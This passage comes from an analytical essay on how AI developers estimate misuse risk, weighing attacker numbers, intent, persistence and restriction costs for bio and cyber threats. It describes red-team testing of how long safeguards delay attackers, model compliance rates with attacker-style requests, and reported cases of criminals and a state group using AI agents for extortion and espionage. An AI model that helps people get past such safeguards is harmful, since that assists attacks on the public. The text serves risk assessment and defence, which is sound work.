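| 5 | Espionage | Governments, defence and communications |

Murray and colleagues do not treat intent as a separate variable, because they think it follows from the type of attacker and the type of attack. This works for established crimes such as ransomware, where the motive is clear and police and security companies have some idea how many gangs there are. It works less well for attacks that an AI system would make possible for the first time. For example, the study excludes hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure because hobbyists generally can't do it today. If an AI system gave them the ability, there would be no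 existing attackers to count, so someone would have to estimate how many hobbyists want to carry out such attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

For each scenario, they first use crime data, past cases and a specialist's judgement to estimate the damage without AI. They then need to know how the four factors would change as attackers use more capable AI systems. They describe a system's capability by the hardest task it can solve in two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws.

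The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to make the estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two limits. After an online discussion led by superforecasters, each expert made a second round of estimates. This scenario required 50 sets of estimates per expert, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

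For AI systems as capable as those of October 2025, estimated damage is higher in seven of the nine scenarios, and damage from phishing by hobbyists increases most. Damage falls for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, but this is partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data, which lowered the average. If AI could reliably solve every benchmark task, the estimated damage would be considerably higher overall.

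No single factor explains the increases. The number of attackers rises for ransomware against small companies but hardly at all for large ones. Attempts per attacker never contribute the most, and the simulated experts cited the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure as reasons. An assessor who holds N, q and a fixed would miss the part of the extra damage in these models that comes from additional attacks.

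The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The simulated experts came close to the humans on probabilities but gave estimates up to 70% lower for the other quantities. In the one scenario that both groups covered, the humans expected a much larger increase in total damage, in places more than ten times as large. The eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore understate the risk. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions directly on the numbers.

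### How long an attacker keeps going

Righetti estimates persistence with a curve that starts from everyone who puts in at least a month of work. About 32% are still trying after three months, 16% after six months, 8% after a year and 4% after two years. He bases the curve on case studies of terrorist plots, records of how attackers prepared, and his survey. He also compares it with how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships, but only as a rough check. He stops at two years because a science graduate who studied any longer could earn a PhD and move to another tier.

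This curve affects how much an AI system has to do before it adds much risk. In the survey, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of making the virus was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. The few people who last a year account for 63% of the expected successes. A system that helps only them leaves out most would-be attackers. To raise the overall success rate substantially, a system would have to get novices to succeed within three to six months, before most of them quit.

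*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses attackers' persistence to judge whether safeguards are good enough. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one considers a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It defines an "attempt" as spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

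They combine two curves. The time-cost curve gives a novice's chance of success after a given amount of time. The "willingness to pay" distribution describes how much time different novices will spend. Together these give the chance that a typical attempt succeeds:

*chance of success = sum over durations of (share of attackers who spend that long × chance of success in that time)*

Safeguards lower this chance by using up the attacker's time. The following invented figures show the effect of safeguards that take two months to get around:

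| Time before giving up | Share of attackers | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 20% | 17% |
| Average | | 4.1% | 2.0% |

The delay halves the average chance of success, mostly because impatient attackers run out of time, but it makes little difference to attackers willing to spend a year. The same safeguards can therefore look effective or nearly useless depending on how persistence varies among attackers, even if the number of attackers is known exactly.

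Clymer and colleagues would measure the delay by having testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests and recording how long it takes. A separate group would work out how much time an attacker loses when the developer bans an account. The developer would then estimate the risk without the AI assistant, with an unprotected assistant, and with a protected one. The extra risk is the difference between the estimates for the protected assistant and for no assistant. The developer must also keep testing after release and respond before the estimate crosses a set limit, for instance by repairing a safeguard or restricting access.

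The number of attackers and the estimate of how long they persist have to rest on the same definition of an attempt. Clymer and colleagues count an attempt once it has lasted two weeks, and Righetti once it has lasted a month. Righetti's persistence curve falls by about half each time the duration doubles, so if the pattern also holds for shorter periods, about twice as many people would reach two weeks as reach a month. An assessor who combined the number of attackers from one definition with the persistence curve from the other would then be wrong by a factor of about two.

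### Whether attackers would use the system

Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of an unrestricted AI system. An attacker who never uses the system gets no uplift from it, so if only half would use it, the average uplift across all attackers is half as large. The share of attackers who use the system is separate from q, because someone can be fully committed to an attack and still prefer familiar tools.

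Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that researchers neglect this question. They wrote 100 requests of the kind an attacker might make in the middle of an operation, such as asking for help with a faulty piece of code, and phrased them neutrally. They put these to three leading models of the time:

| Model | Agreed to help | Answered correctly |
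|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 33% |

The models refused more often when a request revealed its purpose, but still helped in 64% to 81% of cases. An assessor might conclude from these results alone that the models posed a serious danger.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda reach a milder conclusion by asking why an attacker would use a given tool. They expect attackers to adopt one if it cuts costs, lets them reach many more victims, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. A chat assistant made existing attackers somewhat faster and helped them learn, but it did not cut costs significantly or let complete novices carry out whole attacks. In assessing the likely damage, they also find that it mostly sped up known techniques. Overall, they rate the risk as moderate.

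They point to phishing as a case in which a new ability did not lead to a matching rise in use. Language models could write convincing emails by late 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023. Another monitoring group saw phishing fall sharply that year after a provider of free web addresses shut down its programme. This suggests that difficulty writing emails was not what limited phishing, although criminals may simply have been slow to adopt the models. Some scammers may not want better emails. The researcher Cormac Herley has argued that they write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

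The moderate rating is a qualitative judgement about chat assistants. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned that more accurate or more automated systems could change it, and attackers soon began using such systems. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic investigated in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

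An estimate of attackers' behaviour can thus go out of date within months, even if it was well reasoned. Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues also use. These are diagrams of linked probabilities in which new evidence about one quantity changes the estimates that depend on it. If investigators find that more criminals are using AI agents, for example, the assessor can revise the probability of such use and recalculate the risk without repeating the capability tests.

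## When the two assumptions lead to different decisions

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that would help people carry out one kind of catastrophic attack. Tier A consists of 50 million novices, and the model raises their chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%. Tier B consists of 30,000 specialists, and the model raises theirs from 10% to 20%. In both tiers, one person in 10 million makes a single attempt in a given year. These numbers are illustrative.

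An assessor who assumes one determined attacker in each tier needs only the uplift. An assessor who weights the tiers by intent multiplies the uplift by the expected number of attempts:

| | Novices (tier A) | Specialists (tier B) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra successes from one attempt | 0.0009 | 0.10 |
| Attempts per year | 5 | 0.003 |
| Extra successes per year | 0.0045 | 0.0003 |

The specialists look about 111 times worse if each tier has one attacker, but the novices look 15 times worse when the tiers are weighted by intent. With that weighting, the model adds one success by a novice every 222 years on average and one by a specialist every 3,333 years.

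The uplift is the same in both calculations, so the reversal comes entirely from the number of attempts. (A determined attacker would probably also keep going for longer than a typical one, which could change the uplift, but the example leaves this out.)

Assuming one attacker per tier implies a specific guess about intent, which is that 1 in 50 million novices and 1 in 30,000 specialists would attack. That makes a specialist 1,667 times as likely to attack as a novice, a ratio few assessors would defend if they saw it written down. The assumption also falls short of the literal worst case, in which everybody attacks. That would produce 45,000 extra successes among novices and 3,000 among specialists, so the novice total would again be 15 times as large.

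### The chance of at least one attempt

One might reply that in a large enough population, somebody will always try. If people decide independently, the chance of this is:

*chance of at least one attempt in a year = 1 − (1 − q)^N*

Here N is the number of people in the tier and q is the intent prevalence. The chance that somebody tries in any given year is about 99% for the novices and 0.3% for the specialists, so the assumption that somebody tries is almost certainly true for the novices and false for the specialists.

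But about five novices try, so counting only one attempt underestimates the harm from them fivefold. Multiplying by the 99% chance of an attempt doesn't fix this, because a probability can't exceed 100% however many attackers there are. Assuming a single attacker is therefore conservative only when fewer than one attempt is expected, as with the specialists, whose risk it overstates 333-fold.

The expected number of attempts is also safer to use because attackers may not decide independently. Righetti points out that terrorism comes in waves, and that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. Suppose the novices made 50 attempts in one year and none in the next nine. The average would still be five a year, with the same expected harm, but the chance of at least one attempt in a randomly chosen year would fall from 99% to 10%.

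### Break-even prevalence

Whether the developer should restrict the model also depends on the downsides of restricting it. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes that the reduction in expected damage from safeguards should in principle outweigh their downsides, including delays to beneficial uses or limits on them.

Let C be the annual cost of a restriction, r the share of extra successes it prevents, Δp the uplift and h the harm per success. With one attempt per attacker, the restriction prevents N × q × Δp × r × h of expected harm a year. Setting this equal to C and solving for q gives the break-even prevalence:

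*q\* = C / (N × Δp × r × h)*

The restriction does more good than harm if intent is more common than q\*, but not if it is rarer.

Suppose that restricting the model for either tier costs $100 million a year and prevents 80% of the extra successes, and that each success does $100 billion of damage. The real cost of a restriction is much harder to establish than this round figure suggests. The break-even prevalence is then:

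- Novices: $100 million / (50 million × 0.0009 × 0.8 × $100 billion), or about 1 in 36 million
- Specialists: $100 million / (30,000 × 0.10 × 0.8 × $100 billion), or about 1 in 2.4 million

The assumed prevalence of 1 in 10 million lies between the two, so the assessor who weights by intent restricts the model for novices and leaves it open to specialists. The assessor who assumes one determined attacker does the opposite in both tiers:

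| Assumption | Harm prevented among novices | Harm prevented among specialists | Decision at a cost of $100 million per tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One determined attacker per tier | $72 million | $8 billion | Restrict specialists only |
| Weighted by intent | $360 million | $24 million | Restrict novices only |

The restriction on novices is worthwhile if they make at least 1.4 attempts a year, and the restriction on specialists is worthwhile if they make at least one every 80 years. The two assumptions lead to different decisions whenever the break-even rate is between one attempt a year and the rate at which people actually make attempts.

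Whether the assessors disagree therefore depends on what the restriction costs. For novices, they disagree if it costs between $72 million and $360 million a year. For specialists, the range is much wider, from $24 million to $8 billion, because the expected number of attempts is far below one. At $10 million per tier, both assessors would adopt the restriction for everyone, and at $10 billion neither would adopt it for anyone.

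The size of the harm matters just as much. Karnofsky looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. At $10 billion per success, the assessor who weights by intent would restrict neither tier, while the one who assumes a determined attacker would still restrict the specialists. Righetti's central estimates imply far greater harm, about 500,000 expected deaths per release of a virus, or $4.4 trillion at his value of about $8.75 million per life. The break-even prevalence then falls to about 1 in 1.6 billion for novices and 1 in 105 million for specialists, and both assessors would restrict both tiers.

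A developer may also be unable to tell novices from specialists. Suppose one restriction covered both tiers for $200 million a year. An assessor who weights by intent would estimate that it prevents $384 million of harm, while one who assumes a determined attacker in each tier would estimate about $8.1 billion. Both would approve it, but they would disagree about which tier to protect against next.

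### Deciding without knowing the prevalence

When US government agencies cannot quantify the benefits of a rule, they use break-even analysis to work out how large the benefits would have to be to justify the cost. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, gives terrorism as an example in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). Officials may know that a rule makes an attack less likely without knowing how likely an attack is.

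Sunstein finds the method most helpful when officials know an upper or lower bound. He compares them to a property company that doesn't know what rent its apartments will fetch. If it needs $800 a month and worse apartments nearby rent for $900, it can go ahead anyway.

Similarly, a developer doesn't need an exact value of q, only enough evidence to tell whether it is above or below q\*. If experts are confident that between 1 in 20 million and 1 in 5 million people in each tier would attack, the whole range is above the break-even prevalence for novices and below the one for specialists, so the developer can decide both cases. If they can only say that the prevalence is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million, the range includes both break-even values, and the developer can't decide either case. When there are no useful bounds, Sunstein recommends that officials spell out what information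 is missing and under what conditions the rule would be justified.

An assessor who has an estimate of q can solve for another quantity, such as how well a safeguard has to work. If q is 1 in 10 million, a $100 million restriction on novices is worth its cost if it prevents at least 22% of their extra successes. The same restriction on specialists would not be worth its cost, because even a perfect one would prevent only $30 million of harm a year.

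Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) do a similar calculation for cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They estimate that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it through a public interface. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, restrictions on access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs for illustration, and the fixed $1 billion limit doesn't account for what the restrictions would cost.

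### How easily the ranking changes

In the example, intent is equally common in both tiers, which there is little reason to expect. The next table varies it among the specialists and keeps it at 1 in 10 million among the novices:

| Specialists who try each year | Average time between attempts | Extra successes per year | Which tier is worse | Harm a restriction on specialists prevents per year |
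|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 333 years | 0.0003 | Novices, 15 times | $24 million |
| 1 in 2.4 million | 80 years | 0.00125 | Novices, 3.6 times | $100 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 33 years | 0.003 | Novices, 1.5 times | $240 million |
| 1 in 667,000 | 22 years | 0.0045 | Equal | $360 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.3 years | 0.03 | Specialists, 6.7 times | $2.4 billion |

The decision about specialists changes once intent is about four times as common as first assumed, and the ranking changes once it is 15 times as common. Estimates of such rare behaviour could easily be wrong by factors this large.

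The Transformer article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* offers some reassurance about specialists. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. This rarity is good evidence against a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, but much weaker evidence against 1 in 667,000, at which 30,000 specialists would make one attempt every 22 years.

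Righetti's estimates for biology show a similar reversal. An AI system that coaches people in laboratory work and planning raises a biology PhD's chance of making and releasing a virus by about 13 percentage points, a science or engineering graduate's by 2.6 points, and anyone else's by 0.2 points. If each group has one determined attacker, the PhDs are the main concern, because the increase for them is about five times that for the graduates.

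Weighted by the number of people and his central estimates of intent, graduates account for about two thirds of the added releases and PhDs for about an eighth, even though intent is five times as common among PhDs after the system arrives. Without AI, PhDs made up most of the risk. A developer trying to reduce the risk the system adds should therefore concentrate on less expert users, whereas an assessor who looked only at which tier is most dangerous today would concentrate on PhDs.

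But this ranking is also uncertain. With his other central estimates unchanged, PhDs would add as much risk as the graduates if 1.6 in a million PhDs tried each year, which is within his 90% range. He also assumes that the system doubles the share of graduates who try. Without that doubling, 0.8 in a million PhDs would be enough. He names intent among PhDs as one of the main sources of uncertainty in his estimate of today's risk.

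In cybersecurity there are far more attacks to count, but the ranking of tiers can still depend on the assessor's choices. Anterola and colleagues estimate that about 73% of the added harm comes from the two least skilled of their five tiers, through phishing, email fraud and common malware. They call this a modelling choice, because they set the numbers for each type of attack to add up to an outside estimate of $500 billion a year in total cyber harm. Their conclusion that the added harm from public access exceeds the $1 billion limit depends less on this choice, because the three more skilled tiers alone contribute about $18 billion.

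### When prevalence cancels out

An assessor can sometimes ignore intent prevalence because it appears on both sides of a comparison. Suppose a second model raises the novices' chance of success to only 0.05%, an uplift of 0.04 percentage points instead of 0.09. If the same people would use either model for the same kind of attack, then:

*harm added by first model / harm added by second model = (N × q × Δp₁ × h) / (N × q × Δp₂ × h) = Δp₁ / Δp₂*

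The first model adds 2.25 times as much harm as the second, whether one novice in a thousand attacks or one in a billion. Capability tests are therefore enough to rank the two models, but deciding how much to pay for the safer one also requires an estimate of how many novices attack. If one novice in 10 million attacks, switching to the second model avoids $250 million of expected harm a year, but if one in a billion does, it avoids only $2.5 million.

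The cancellation also fails if more would-be attackers use one model than the other. If the second model is free and three times as many use it, it adds more harm than the first despite its smaller uplift. A model can also change the number of attempts. In the SaferAI study of cyberattacks, the number of attacks generally rises with AI, though it falls for state espionage.

An assessor comparing tiers normally has to account for the prevalence of intent in each. If intent is equally common in both, as in the original example, q cancels but the number of people remains, so the novices stay 15 times worse at any shared value of q. If intent is more common in one tier, the assessor needs to know at least the ratio of the two prevalences. In the example, knowing that specialists are at most five times as likely to attack as novices would be enough to rank the tiers, even if nobody knew how common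 intent was in either.

Comparing kinds of harm is harder because both q and h change. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that the damage depends on which attackers a capability appeals to, and is greater if those attackers are both highly capable and intent on doing a lot of harm. Defenders may also respond differently to different kinds of harm. Karnofsky expects early cases of AI-assisted fraud to lead banks to improve their detection before the losses become too large, so an assessor who multiplies today's success rate by many years of attempts could overestimate the harm from fraud. An epidemic might do most of its damage before defenders can learn from it.

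Anterola and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to apply one method to both cyber and biological risk. They gave illustrative values for the number of cyberattacks and the damage from each, but assigned neither value for biology. Instead, they outlined a possible trigger based on how much a model multiplies the chance that a biological attack succeeds, with a doubling as an example. The number of people who try cancels out of this ratio if the model doesn't change it, so an assessor can use the ratio without knowing how many attackers there are.

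A developer can learn little from such a ratio about whether a restriction is worth imposing. In the example, the novices' chance of success rises tenfold and the specialists' only twofold, but each specialist's chance rises by far more in absolute terms. John Mueller and Mark Stewart make a similar criticism of how US officials assess terrorism. In a summary reproduced in *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Schneier, 2011), they fault officials for focusing on worst cases and assessing relative instead of absolute risk, after a decade in which increases in domestic security spending totaled more than $1 trillion.

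When a developer weighs harm against benefit, the prevalence of attackers does not cancel out, because a restriction costs legitimate users just as much when there are fewer attackers. If only one novice in a billion would attack, the model still makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, but the $100 million restriction prevents only $3.6 million of expected harm a year.

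## The arguments for assuming the worst about motivation

An assessor who assumes a determined attacker can decide on a restriction without estimating how many people would attack. The arguments for making this assumption are that the harm could be severe, attackers react to defences, intent can change quickly, estimates of intent are hard to check, and there is little data.

### A single success could be catastrophic

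Some attacks would be catastrophic if they succeeded even once. In a large enough population, a few people will want to carry out such an attack whatever the consequences for themselves. If an AI system makes the attack feasible for that whole population, somebody will eventually succeed, so the assessor may as well assume an attacker from the start.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. He imagines a world in which anybody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people would then probably destroy at least one city each, and the threat of punishment wouldn't stop them.

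The more damage a single attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, he expects civilisation would probably last no more than a few years.

This argument includes an estimate of how common harmful intent is. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. At one in a million, the earlier example would have 50 such people among the novices, but only a 3% chance of at least one among the specialists. Bostrom also suggests that when only people in a particular type of laboratory can use a dangerous technology, screening job applicants more closely could noticeably reduce the risk.

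His figure is also far above Righetti's central estimate for people without a science degree, which is 0.01 attempts per million people per year. Bostrom counts people who would act if mass destruction were really easy, while Righetti counts only those who put in at least a month of work in a given year. An assessor therefore can't apply the size of the residual in Bostrom's scenario to an attack that is still difficult.

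Bostrom could reply that the residual's exact size hardly matters. He estimates that halving it would cut the risk of such devastation by only 5% to 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take. Suppose the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold step equally likely, and the residual is just large enough to cover the whole range. Halving the residual lowers it by 0.3 of a step, and the range has six steps, so this averts devastation in about 5% of cases. If the range covers only three steps, the figure is 10%. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, responding to Bostrom, nevertheless proposes shrinking the residual through deradicalisation.

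Bostrom's calculation works only if harm has a threshold, so that civilisation either falls or survives. In Righetti's model, by contrast, each release of a virus is expected to cause about 500,000 deaths, so half as many attackers would mean about half as many deaths.

When the potential harm is severe enough, even a very low attempt rate is sufficient, as the break-even calculation for an epidemic showed. But an assessor who reasons this way is still weighting by intent. Leaving out the attempt rate altogether requires a different decision rule.

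### Maximin when restriction also costs lives

The decision rule usually proposed is maximin, under which a decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons for precautions against worst cases: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs of acting come now and the benefits come much later, and sometimes nobody knows the probabilities. The first two are reasons to do ordinary cost-benefit analysis properly, so only the third supports a different rule.

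Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses conditions for maximin from the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner. The conditions are that the chooser can't assign probabilities, cares little about the gains that caution gives up, and would find the riskier option's worst outcome unacceptable. In Gardiner's example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should take the second. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic.

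Restrictions on AI rarely sacrifice as little as the $50 difference in Gardiner's example. Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to make people worse off.

Maximin works especially badly when both options can kill. Suppose that releasing a biology model could at worst lead to an engineered epidemic that kills 10 million people, and that restricting it could at worst slow the response to a natural pandemic, leading to 12 million deaths. An assessor who follows maximin has to release the model, but would have to restrict it if the second figure were 8 million. The decision depends only on which worst case is larger, regardless of how likely each one is. If restriction instead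 leads to a steady 10,000 deaths a year, the assessor has to restrict the model and accept those deaths, however unlikely it is that anyone would start the epidemic.

Sunstein still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and caution doesn't sacrifice much. Refusing a few requests that have hardly any legitimate use could meet that standard. A broad limit on help with biology probably could not, so the developer would have to estimate how likely an attack is.

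### Attackers react to defences

Unlike a hurricane, a terrorist may respond to a city's defenses by choosing another city. If attackers adapt in this way, the frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to what they will do next. Some analysts conclude that an assessor should stop estimating how often people attack and instead plan for an opponent who looks for weaknesses.

In 2008 the US National Research Council criticised a bioterrorism risk assessment that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had produced in 2006. The assessment compared the risks from the deliberate release of 28 biological agents. Its model divided an attack into stages, and experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' decisions. The council considered this method appropriate for natural disasters but not for people who observe the country's defences and adapt. It wrote that the probability of terrorists choosing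 a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had fixed this and other problems.

The council also recommended dropping the model's first stage, which estimated how often terrorist groups start an attack. This does not clearly support setting the probability of attack to one, because the council criticized DHS for reporting only relative risks when decision-makers need some sense of how large the probabilities are. It also wanted better models of terrorists' choices, which require evidence about their aims.

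Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how an estimate of an attacker's behavior can become wrong once the attacker learns it. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and an attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defenders may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to succeed. The attacker therefore chooses the third, and the attacks that the experts ranked as most likely never happen.

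Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, makes a related objection, that the standard formula in the title ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose a company's defences stop 90% of attacks on good days and 10% on bad days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. Attackers can tell them apart, and strike on 10% of good days and 90% of bad ones. The average threat and the average vulnerability are both 50%, so multiplying them gives a 25% chance of a successful attack on a given day, when the actual chance is 41%.

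Adaptation also changes where a defender should spend money. According to Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) in *Nature plays with dice*, the best policy against chance events is to concentrate resources where they do the most good, whereas the best policy against an opponent is to spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site.

The same applies to an AI developer with a fixed budget for safeguards. Suppose that, without safeguards, an attempt at one kind of misuse, X, does $10 billion of expected damage, and an attempt at another kind, Y, does $6 billion. The budget buys eight units of protection, and each unit lowers one of these figures by $1 billion:

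| Safeguards | Damage left per attempt | Average if 80% of attackers always choose X | Damage if attackers choose the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight units on X | X: $2 billion; Y: $6 billion | $2.8 billion | $6 billion |
| Six units on X, two on Y | X: $4 billion; Y: $4 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |

An assessor who relies on past frequencies would put all defensive effort into preventing X, and so would one who assumes that every attacker will always attempt X because it is the gravest harm. Attackers who adapt to the defences undermine both approaches. An assessor who assumes that attackers take the best route has to work out that route again each time the defences change.

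In a technical reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) also objected that the attackers in the council's proposed models always know which choices will do the most damage, so the models "become worst-case based planning". It argued that even the US government can't always predict the consequences of a biological attack, and that terrorists have less sophisticated tools. An analyst would need to know what consequences the terrorists expect, and DHS said no such data exist. It added that the intelligence analysts who supplied its probabilities had already taken terrorists' objectives into account.

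This is a good reply to anyone who treats attackers as perfect planners, but it doesn't justify using probabilities that stay the same whatever the defender does. Two years later, the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found it "philosophically suitable" to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequences. That is compatible with Cox's criticism, because a function doesn't have to be a simple product of independent terms.

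Most of this debate is about which attack people choose rather than how many people want to attack. If five novices a year want to cause mass harm, blocking one route may send them to another, but it doesn't increase their number. Even an assessor who accepts everything Cox and the council say about adaptation needs the number of attackers to estimate total harm.

### Intent can change faster than a release

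A war, a new extremist movement or a widely reported attack can increase the number of would-be attackers within weeks. Bostrom expects that one attack with an easily made bomb would put the idea in everybody's mind. A developer that released a model in calmer times may be unable to withdraw it. On this argument, the developer should plan for the highest level of intent that could ever arise among the model's users.

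The argument is strongest for open-weight models. As Zhang explains, a developer that hosts its own model can update safety filters, watch how people use it, revoke access or shut the system down. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this, and others must do more to limit the damage. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) considers how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an attack.

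A decision that lasts ten years calls for an estimate of intent over all ten years, which can be far below the peak. Suppose that novices make five attempts a year in normal times and 50 during one bad year each decade, for a total of 95. An assessor who looked only at a normal year would expect 50 attempts over the decade, which is 45 too few, and one who assumed that every year was as bad as the worst would expect 500, which is 405 too many.

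Defenders of the argument can answer that the developer of an open-weight model loses the chance to react. If the developer of a hosted model noticed the surge and cut off access after a month, attackers would have the model's help in about 49 of the 95 attempts, compared with all 95 if the weights were open. Irreversibility nearly doubles the harm here even though the model and the attackers are the same. The gap would be smaller if the developer of the hosted model noticed late, and larger if surges were longer or more frequent.

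The benefit of withholding a model also depends on what other developers release. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models lag the leading closed models by six months to a year. If a comparable open model would appear in six months anyway, withholding this one prevents only six months of extra harm. This reasoning is harder to accept when every developer relies on it, because each can then cite the next one's release as a reason to go ahead.

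Another reason to delay a decision, Sunstein notes, is that uncertainty sometimes turns into measurable risk as information comes in. He adds that delay can itself cause serious harm, including large numbers of deaths, as in a pandemic. A developer has good reason to demand a larger margin of safety before releasing a model's weights than before offering the same model through its own service. The size of that margin still depends on how large and frequent the surges in intent could be.

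### A determined attacker is easier to test

Someone testing a safeguard can describe a determined attacker in advance, pay people to act as one, and record what they achieve. An outside auditor can repeat the test. An estimate of how many people would attack is much harder to check, and the company that makes it may have billions of dollars at stake in the answer.

In the earlier example, the developer should restrict the model for novices if more than 1 in 36 million of them would attack. The developer would therefore restrict it if assessors estimated 1 in 10 million, but not if they estimated 1 in 40 million. No laboratory experiment could show which estimate is right. A company that wants to release the model has a reason to prefer the lower one, and its staff may lean that way without intending to deceive.

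Zhang proposes that assessors specify the attacker before they run a test, and compares this to the analysis plans that medical researchers write before a trial. Researchers who commit to a plan can't later switch to whichever measure gives the most convenient result. Without a shared description of the attacker, two companies may appear to measure the same risk while making different assumptions. The design basis threat serves a similar purpose for nuclear plants.

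The DHS assessment is an example of risk figures that outsiders couldn't check. DHS divided the figures by a constant that it did not specify, which, according to the National Research Council, made it impossible to reproduce any particular result or test it independently. The fault lay in how DHS reported its results, though, and a developer could avoid it by publishing its estimate of intent and the evidence for it.

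Critics can object that assuming a determined attacker only replaces one guess with another. The tester still has to decide how much time and money the attacker has, and these choices can change the result as much as a prevalence figure does. Zhang describes cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded more often with larger computing budgets, which let them process more text. Earlier tests with small budgets had underestimated what an attacker could do. A company that wants a reassuring result can therefore choose a small budget instead of a low prevalence figure.

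When a test assumes a determined attacker, an auditor can see the test's budget and run it again with a larger one. This helps anyone who wants to compare models or find out whether a safeguard works. But a developer deciding what a restriction is worth still needs an estimate of how common such attackers are.

### Trial participants as stand-ins

The tractability argument also depends on who plays the attacker. Participants in an uplift trial have only agreed to take part in a study. They have no cause to die for, and nobody expects them to give up their savings or their freedom.

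Real attackers may try harder than trial participants, but they also face obstacles that participants don't. They may have to obtain restricted materials, hide their work from neighbours and colleagues, and worry about arrest. A participant who works openly in a supervised laboratory could therefore do better than an equally skilled attacker in a garage.

One might hope that a trial at least gives a lower limit on uplift, because participants are less motivated, but it doesn't. These invented figures show how the error can go either way:

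| Task | Participants, without and with AI | Determined attackers, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and combining published information | 5% and 20%: uplift 15 points | 30% and 40%: uplift 10 points |
| Long and difficult laboratory work | 0% and 1%: uplift 1 point | 1% and 20%: uplift 19 points |

In the first task, determined attackers eventually find much of the information on their own, so the AI system helps them less. In the second, most participants quit before the system has much chance to help. Zhang similarly warns that trial results depend on who takes part, how long they have, and which tasks they get. Decision-makers often don't know where a study's assumptions stop applying.

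Researchers can narrow the gap in motivation between trial participants and determined attackers by paying participants for success, giving them months instead of days, and recruiting people who have finished long projects before. These participants are reasonable stand-ins for an attacker who spends a stated amount of time on a stated technical task. Their behavior cannot show how someone ready to kill would behave, and no ethical trial could recruit such people and help them. Assessors can therefore simulate an attacker who works persistently to a deadline, but they can only assume the willingness to make personal sacrifices that is part of worst-case motivation.

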